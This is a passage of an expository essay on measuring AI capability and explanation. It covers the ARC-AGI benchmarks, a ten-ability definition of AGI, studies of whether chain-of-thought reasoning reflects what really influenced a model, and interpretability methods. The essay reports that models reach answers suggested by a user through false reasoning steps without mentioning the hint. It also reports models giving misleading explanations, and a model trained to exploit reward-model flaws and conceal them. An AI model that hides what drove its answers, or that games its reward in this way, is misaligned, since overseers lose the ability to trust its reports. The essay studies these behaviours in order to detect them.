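In July OpenAI had complained that the standard setup made an earlier model look worse than it was. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it retained its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that software built for the benchmark was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. Letting a model retain its reasoning is sensible, because people keep their train of thought between moves.

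The adapter result is strong evidence that the model learned efficiently from experience within the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Prior knowledge, the other term in Chollet's denominator, is much harder to assess, because a model may have trained on thousands of puzzle games before it meets a new one. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* makes a similar criticism of specialised systems built for the earlier tests. Not every good score needs vast training, though. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, which would have been a remarkable result in 2025.

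ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. It has said that the series measures the remaining gap between AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person can. A perfect score on one version therefore closes part of the gap, but no single version could show that the whole gap had closed. Replacing a test soon after machines pass it is consistent with that purpose, although it can look like unfairly changing the standard.

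### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they try to list everything a machine would need to do so. Their list follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on how human test scores correlate. Each of the ten abilities on the list contributes up to 10 points.

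| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

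The separate scores are more informative than the total. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90%, yet by the next day it would forget everything it had learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all the scores. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Different weights would change the total.

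By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a poor guide to current models, which have improved greatly, especially at reasoning. Their ability to store memories may have changed less. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that ordinary engineering would probably close every other gap, but that lasting memory needed a breakthrough because a model's weights stay fixed after training.

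Developers work around this limit by giving models a long text or files for notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. The provider adapter looks like one, since it makes up for missing memory by preserving and condensing earlier reasoning. Chollet accepts it as a fair way to play, but Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably give it no credit as long-term memory.

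They disagree because Hendrycks and colleagues care whether a machine has the underlying ability or gets its result by compensating with another one. Someone who cares only about performance should ask whether the workaround still works after weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not, and a sufficiently long test could check this without looking inside the machine.

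### Passing without anyone knowing how

Researchers once expected some of these tests to distinguish comprehension from a simulation of it. Morgenstern recommended Winograd schemas for that purpose. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, observed that no program could score above 60% on an eighth-grade science exam, but in 2019 his institute's program scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions. Programs took longer to pass ARC. Neural networks have now passed all three tests, and their developers can explain only small parts of how the networks did it.

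The scores could mean that the machines understand or that the tests never required understanding. We cannot tell which from the scores alone, because a network could choose "the councilmen" by using knowledge about councils or a statistical association between words. The example about lions gives some reason to suspect that networks rely on associations on the Winograd schemas. There is much less reason to suspect this on ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to discover the rules of a new game and then act on them for many moves. But it would be a mistake to treat our ignorance of how a network works as evidence that it does not understand, since nobody knew how it worked when it was failing either.

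The ignorance does make it harder to predict where a machine will fail next. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, a difference people would barely notice, and found that models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the models had trouble seeing the larger grids, not reasoning about them. The original scores did not reveal this weakness, just as a model's correct definition of a concept may not reveal that the model will misapply it.

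Some systems that solve ARC puzzles are easier to follow than others. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program without neural networks whose reasoning a person can read in full. It scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scores 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses several copies of a language model to write and test small programs that transform the grids, and a further stage can revise their answers.

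Anyone who can read code can see what such a program does to a grid. If the system submits the program's output unchanged, the code accurately shows how the input grid became the answer. It does not show how the language model came to write that program instead of another.

ARC-AGI-3 also records every move, so examiners can study how a model played. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize researchers reviewed 160 replays, along with the reasoning the models wrote as they played, to find out where they had gone wrong. Both models had scored below 1%. A replay reliably shows what a model did, but the written reasoning helps explain the moves only if it reflects what led the model to make them.

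## Do models' stated reasons match their behaviour?

An explanation of a model's answer implies something about how the model would have answered a different input, so an examiner can test the explanation without looking inside the network. The examiner changes part of the input, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the explanation gave any reason to expect that result.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns a random whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, for instance by saying 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, which does not change what the function does, Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They also tested whether the surrounding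 code caused the error and found that it did not. Gemma would therefore have explained its own behaviour correctly if it had attributed the mistake to the input names, but not if it had attributed it to the surrounding code, however reasonable that sounded.

### Planted hints

Researchers rarely know in advance what influences a model's answer, so many plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their prompts included a cue favouring one answer, such as a suggestion from the user or a series of worked examples in which the answer was always (A).

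Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the test with 3!, which means 1 × 2 × 3. When asked whether this equals (A) 3 or (B) 6, a model multiplies the numbers and picks (B). If the user suggests (A), the model writes that 3! = 3 and picks (A). Its chain of thought now reaches the user's answer through a false step, without mentioning the user. Turpin and colleagues found that such suggestions regularly swayed models' answers, even though the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought.

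The best-known figures come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which tested two models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, known as reasoning models. The researchers put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off.

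Young repeated the experiment with twelve models whose weights are public. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75%, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader criterion, and the model may have changed between the studies.

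The choice of judge makes a large difference even within Young's data. His other method first searched the chain of thought for phrases such as "the professor believes", and used a panel of three models only if it found none.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
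| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79% | 88% |

The phrase search and Claude's grading differ most on the hint that a professor favours an answer. A model can write that a professor favours B, say that it will check for itself, and then reason its way to B. The phrase search counts this as acknowledging the hint. Claude was instructed to count the hint only if the reasoning depended on it, which is closer to what a process account requires. Tests with planted hints therefore show that models often leave out what influenced them, but don't give one reliable figure for how often.

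Young also searched the final answers, which are all that many users see, for keywords related to the hint. About 88% of the chains of thought contained one, compared with 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised, but his prompt asked them only to select an option, so it is unsurprising that many did little else.

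A hint in the user's message is also hard to miss, but models that work as agents pick up information from emails, notes and files they read through software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or through a tool. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

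Gema and colleagues counted a chain of thought only if it stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, and a mention alone was not enough. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than a message. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Some of this gap may be an artefact. Only about half of the answers agreed with the user's preference, and some of those probably agreed by coincidence, leaving the model no decision to report. If evidence from tools has less influence on answers, such coincidences will be more common when the evidence comes through a tool.

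### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests often mistake an incomplete account for an unfaithful one. An account can leave something out without being false. A chain of thought has to be selective because it is a single line of words, while a network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once. Parcalabescu and Frank add that we should not expect a model to mention a hint it has not recognised, such as a pattern in the worked examples.

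Zaman and Srivastava tested their idea by having three small models attempt each question many times. When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions, while the other two models did so for fewer than 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option.

At least one mention in 16 attempts is a lenient standard. A model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would still meet it for about 89% of questions, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Users normally read one explanation, and if it omits the factor that decided the answer, they will wrongly expect the same answer without that factor. Zaman and Srivastava argue more convincingly that the written steps can affect the answer even if they don't mention the hint. In the 3! example, the user's suggestion may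 really have led the model to (A) through the false step. Their experiments suggest that part of a hint's effect on the answer does come through chains of thought like this one.

Counting acknowledgements has another weakness, because a model that always attributed its answer to the hint would get a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-8B. They showed models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion. After a model had agreed with the user, they asked whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. The replies did not show whether the opinion had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B always said yes, including when the opinion had made no difference, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B never did, even when the opinion had changed its answer.

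Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a score that penalises false confessions as well as omissions. A second model reads the chain of thought and tries to tell whether the hint changed the answer. Its score is

√(share of influential hints it detects × share of harmless hints it correctly dismisses).

If a chain of thought always attributes the answer to the hint, the second model detects every influential hint but also wrongly flags every harmless one, so the score is √(1 × 0) = 0.

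Hase and Potts trained models to write chains of thought that would help another model predict how they would answer changed versions of a question. Training improved the prediction score by about 35 points when the change was removing a hint, but by only 2 points when the changes were more general, such as asking about the most common case instead of the least common. The gains also did not carry over to hints against an answer instead of for one. A model can evidently learn to report a familiar kind of hint without getting much better at describing the rest of its reasoning.

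### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Planted hints work only on models that a hint can mislead, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that such models are becoming rarer. They propose a test that works on ordinary answers. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict what the model will say about a similar case. The test has four steps:

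1. A model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers find another patient in the same dataset who differs in one or two details, such as age.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about the new patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
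4. The first model gives its answer about the new patient, and the researchers mark the predictions.

Using real records avoids the medically impossible patients that artificial edits can produce. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models with five predictors, and randomly varied whether a model explained itself before or after answering.

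Their measure is the normalized simulatability gain. Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it. Then

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations eliminated 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse.

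| Family | Gain for each model, smallest first |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B to 32B) | 11%, 16%, 24%, 29%, 34%, 36% |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 18%, 37%, 34%, 35% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 33%, 34%, 35% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 27%, 34%, 28% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 31%, 28% |

Overall, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The Qwen models' explanations for users averaged 135 words and helped more than their chains of thought, which were more than five times as long. The average gain was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse.

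The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12, partly because the weaker ones often predicted, without an explanation, that the answer would change when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same without an explanation, and in 20% with one. All five predictors were language models, but *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test that also included human participants, and Mayne and colleagues say that its results were also positive.

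Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, by between 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models gave different predictions for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors guessed the model's answer for this second employee correctly when given its own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

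Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. The advantage is consistent but small. Models' own explanations gave gains of 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for explanations from other model families, so roughly nine tenths of the benefit was available from another model's explanation. The remainder need not come from a model observing its own computation, because the same general tendencies could shape both its decisions and its explanations. For example, a model that usually gives weight to length of service may also tend to mention it.

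Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged knowledge in another way and found none. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same records of how edits to the prompt had changed Qwen's answers. Qwen was then no better than Llama at predicting how new edits would change Qwen's answers. The result was the same when they swapped the models' roles.

### When the explanation points the wrong way

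Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after seeing it. The rate ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the smallest Qwen model. The label is a little strong, because an explanation can meet the definition even if all five would have been wrong without it, though at least one of the study's examples deserves it.

In a moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. The numbers were still equal and the principle still favoured going straight on, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

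The stated principle cannot explain both choices. A preference for sparing women could, but two answers are too few to establish that preference. A reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt its explanation, which is clear, relevant and morally respectable.

The wider results give little support for the idea that models hide their prejudices. When models predicted incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble explaining how they use complicated but relevant information.

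### Asking for the change that would reverse the answer

A model can also propose the test itself by giving a counterfactual self-explanation, a small edit to the input that is supposed to reverse its answer. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, give the example of a model that classifies a film review as negative because the review calls the film dull, predictable and unable to engage the audience. Asked for a minimal edit that would make the review positive, the model rewrites it to call the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The model then classifies the new version, and the edit succeeds if the answer has changed.

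Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the share of edits that reversed the model's answer, averaged over three ways of asking.

| Model | Film reviews | Does one sentence follow from another? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3, 1B | 4% | 20% |
| LLaMA-3, 3B | 46% | 23% |
| LLaMA-3, 8B | 90% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3, 70B | 89% | 88% |
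| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5, 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72B | 87% | 94% |

They calculate that each doubling in size goes with about 12 more percentage points of successful edits, and call scale the strongest determinant of explanation quality. Mayne and colleagues found a much less regular pattern. Gains rose steadily with size for Qwen 3 but stopped rising after the second-smallest Gemma 3 model, and the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before training.

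These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kalyvas and colleagues' improvement averages 12 points per doubling, but nearly all of it comes from the smaller models. Qwen gained nothing between 32B and 72B, and on film reviews LLaMA gained nothing between 8B and 70B. Mayne and colleagues also suggest that size matters only up to a modest level of ability. Young's smallest model had 7 billion weights, so his study would have missed most of the improvement.

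The tests also measure different skills. To reverse its verdict on a film, a model only has to write a review that almost any reader would call favourable. A 1B model fails largely because it is bad at following instructions and writing text. A larger model's success shows that it can identify what makes a review positive, but not that it can identify why it called the original negative.

Edits can be more informative when the model's answer is wrong. In another of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly classifies "An animal is running outside" as implying that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The animal could be a horse. The model then changes "animal" to "cat" and correctly rejects the implication. The edit suggests that the model's original answer depended on whether the two sentences could both be true, not on whether one followed from the other.

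Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the important words before editing them. This made the explanations more plausible, as the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important. The researchers say that it also made the explanations less faithful, but that is true only compared with keeping the original question and answer in the conversation. Compared with the plain request, faithfulness barely changed. Averaged over all models and both tasks, listing the words first reversed 63% of answers and the plain request reversed 62%.

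### What tests of behaviour leave open

All these tests compare one answer with another, but a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Two attempts at the same question will then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. An examiner who asked once before an edit and once after it would often attribute a chance difference to the edit.

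To account for chance variation in responses, Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version and counted an edit as effective only if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues used single answers, but estimated how much chance had reduced the gain they measured. A predictor that always gave Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with the measured 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91%, compared with 35%. Chance therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall.

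*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a missing comma can change a model's answer. Removing a hint also alters the wording and length of the question, and either might be enough to change the answer. The model would then be right not to mention the hint, but the test would count this as an omission. Collecting more answers does not solve this problem, but examiners can guard against it by also making edits that should not matter and measuring how often the answer still changes.

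Parcalabescu and Frank make the more basic objection that none of the tests they reviewed measures faithfulness, because none examines the model's computation. They argue that the tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs agree with each other. Faithful explanations should be consistent with the model's other answers, but unfaithful ones can be too, because a network might compute its answers and explanations in unrelated ways that happen to agree. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely, which is hard to explain if the tests all measure one property.

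Their objection applies more to successes than to failures. GPT-5.2's two decisions about the car are good evidence against its stated principle, whatever was happening inside the network. But an explanation can pass by predicting behaviour correctly even if its account of the mechanism is false. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the one, for example, is apparently false, but someone who believed it would correctly predict 95 for 36 + 59, and would do equally well on other sums. Even a wrong answer might not reveal that the account is false. An answer of 85 could come from forgetting to carry, or from the model's actual method if its rough total was too low.

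## Can researchers recover how a network reached its answer?

To refute Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one when adding 36 and 59, researchers had to find out what the network did. Anyone who has a model's weights can record every step of its calculation, but the full record is far too long to read. Researchers therefore have to condense it into a much shorter account, and they can make mistakes in doing so.

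A single step in a network's computation explains almost nothing about how it reached its answer. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, units that each combine many inputs into one activation, and the model's knowledge is spread across them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

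Individual neurons are hard to interpret when they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In a well-known image network, for example, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used this example to argue that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, known as superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

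Any description short enough to read also leaves things out. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of researchers who correctly identify a component that retrieves facts about Paris but miss others that do the same job. A network may also use concepts that people have no words for.

### Highlighting the input

An early approach was to highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the answer. Researchers identified these parts by calculating how much a slight change to each word or pixel would affect the output.

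In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran "sanity checks" on several of these methods. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and ran the methods again. Some methods highlighted much the same pixels as before, so they could not have been explaining how the trained network made its decision. Barez and colleagues cite this result and add that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same answer.

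Even a reliable method of this kind would not show whether the model carries when it adds. All four digits of 36 + 59 affect the answer either way, so researchers have to know what the model does between the question and the answer.

### Finding features

If concepts are overlapping patterns, researchers can try to separate them. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few patterns:

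x ≈ h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. Each d is a fixed pattern across those activations, and the h in front of it measures how strongly the pattern is present. The autoencoder has many more patterns than the model has neurons at that point, but training penalises it for using more than a few at once. Researchers call these patterns features. To label a feature, they collect the passages of text in which it is strongest and look for what the passages have in common.

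A feature can have a neat label even if the model doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on the answer. Sparse autoencoders also have trouble with a version of the 2018 check, because the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish a trained network from one with random weights. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on criticisms of the field, mentions that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

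### Tracing the steps and testing the trace

Lindsey and colleagues went further and traced how features affect one another. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which 30 million features do the work of the original model's neurons.
2. They run a prompt through it. Where its activations differ from the original's, they add an error term to make up the difference.
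3. They calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is a graph, with features as points and their effects as arrows.
4. They remove the points and arrows that made little difference, and group features with related meanings by hand.
5. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step matters most because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes two simple interventions. Researchers can set a neuron to zero, or copy an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, which is called patching.

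One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples shows how such a test works. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas first, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained features for Texas, so the researchers suppressed them and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that a step representing the state affects the answer. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using that link as well.

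Interventions can mislead too. If researchers switch a feature off and the answer stays the same, the feature may have been idle, or another part of the network may have compensated for its loss. A very strong intervention could also change the answer in a way that has little to do with how the model normally works. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal strength to make the model give a synonym instead of an antonym.

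### How the model adds

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two routes. In the approximate route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together, the two routes are enough to determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The rough total can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer.

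The researchers checked their labels by recording each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found that the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995. The journal's volumes are counted from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does.

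The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where the model said it had carried the 1. They found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method in this conversation, where it would be asked how it got the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, saying that the model learned to add through one process and to imitate people's explanations of addition through another.

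The model's account was partly right. It described adding 6 and 9, and the lookup-table feature does something close to that. But it also described carrying a 1 and adding the tens exactly, which the model did not do.

### What the traces miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An examiner using the method as it stood in 2025 would usually have had no account of how the model reached its answer to compare with the model's own explanation.

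Some of what the method misses is in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of each layer that moves information from one token to another, because it copies the original model's attention patterns. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives the opposite of "small" in French. The features for "antonym" seem to affect the features for "large" by changing where the model attends, and the graph cannot show this.

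Each graph also covers only one token. Barez and colleagues note that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse, and a long chain of thought contains thousands.

The absence of a mechanism is particularly hard to show. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they found features for the planned rhyme word before the start of the line in about half the poems. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the tool may have missed the plan. Similarly, the researchers have good evidence for the two addition routes, but they could have overlooked a feature that represents the carried 1.

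Even so, the method can reveal influences that a model has learned not to mention. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One supposed flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training had also penalised the model for talking about the flaws. A feature representing them was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a chat, but on only one of them without that formatting. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this and related features, the probability that the model would begin such a verse in one test fell from about 48% to 12%. They already knew about the hidden goal, which must have made it much easier to find.

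### The dispute over single neurons

Learned features belong to a second network, which only approximates the one under examination. Researchers could do without this second network if they could read the neurons themselves. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of neurons needs no more active units than one in terms of learned features. They used the neurons directly to trace how models compute answers.

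In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in 2019, but now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

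Much of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that a neuron's jobs often look unrelated only because people haven't seen how they grew out of each other. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history makes sense, but a critic could count two jobs where he counts one. He acknowledges that the percentage depends on this choice and on how weak an activation can be and still need explaining.

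*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, tests descriptions of neurons by using them to make predictions. Given a short description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though this is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text. Tigges and colleagues also switched off neurons in the model under study, which made its predictions worse, and then substituted activations simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This second test is much harder to pass with a vague description. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

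Anthropic published similar findings in November, three years after it had argued that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated apart from the name, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. To read what neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

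Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that each side may be right about a different part of the network. She thinks that models pack overlapping concepts into the channel that carries information between layers, but not into the neurons themselves.

A more practical objection is that a model can have readable neurons and still use too many for a person to read about. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model while increasing its prediction error by 2.9%. That model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, and the 92% figure excludes one group that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 open models and counted the neurons that each had to keep. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller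 share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions for a single token in the largest model would take more than three days.

An examiner would not need to read the description of every neuron, because most have no bearing on the question. For example, someone checking whether a model carried the one in an addition can ignore the neurons that make it reply in English. But even with accurate descriptions, someone still has to choose which neurons matter and summarise what they do together.

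If Cammarata is right, testing a machine by examining its internals would take less work and be easier to check. Examiners would not have to train a replacement model for every system, and they would avoid the replacement's error terms, which leave part of the computation unexplained. Two teams would also start with the same units, whereas sparse autoencoders can find different features in each training run. Some uses of neurons are already practical. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

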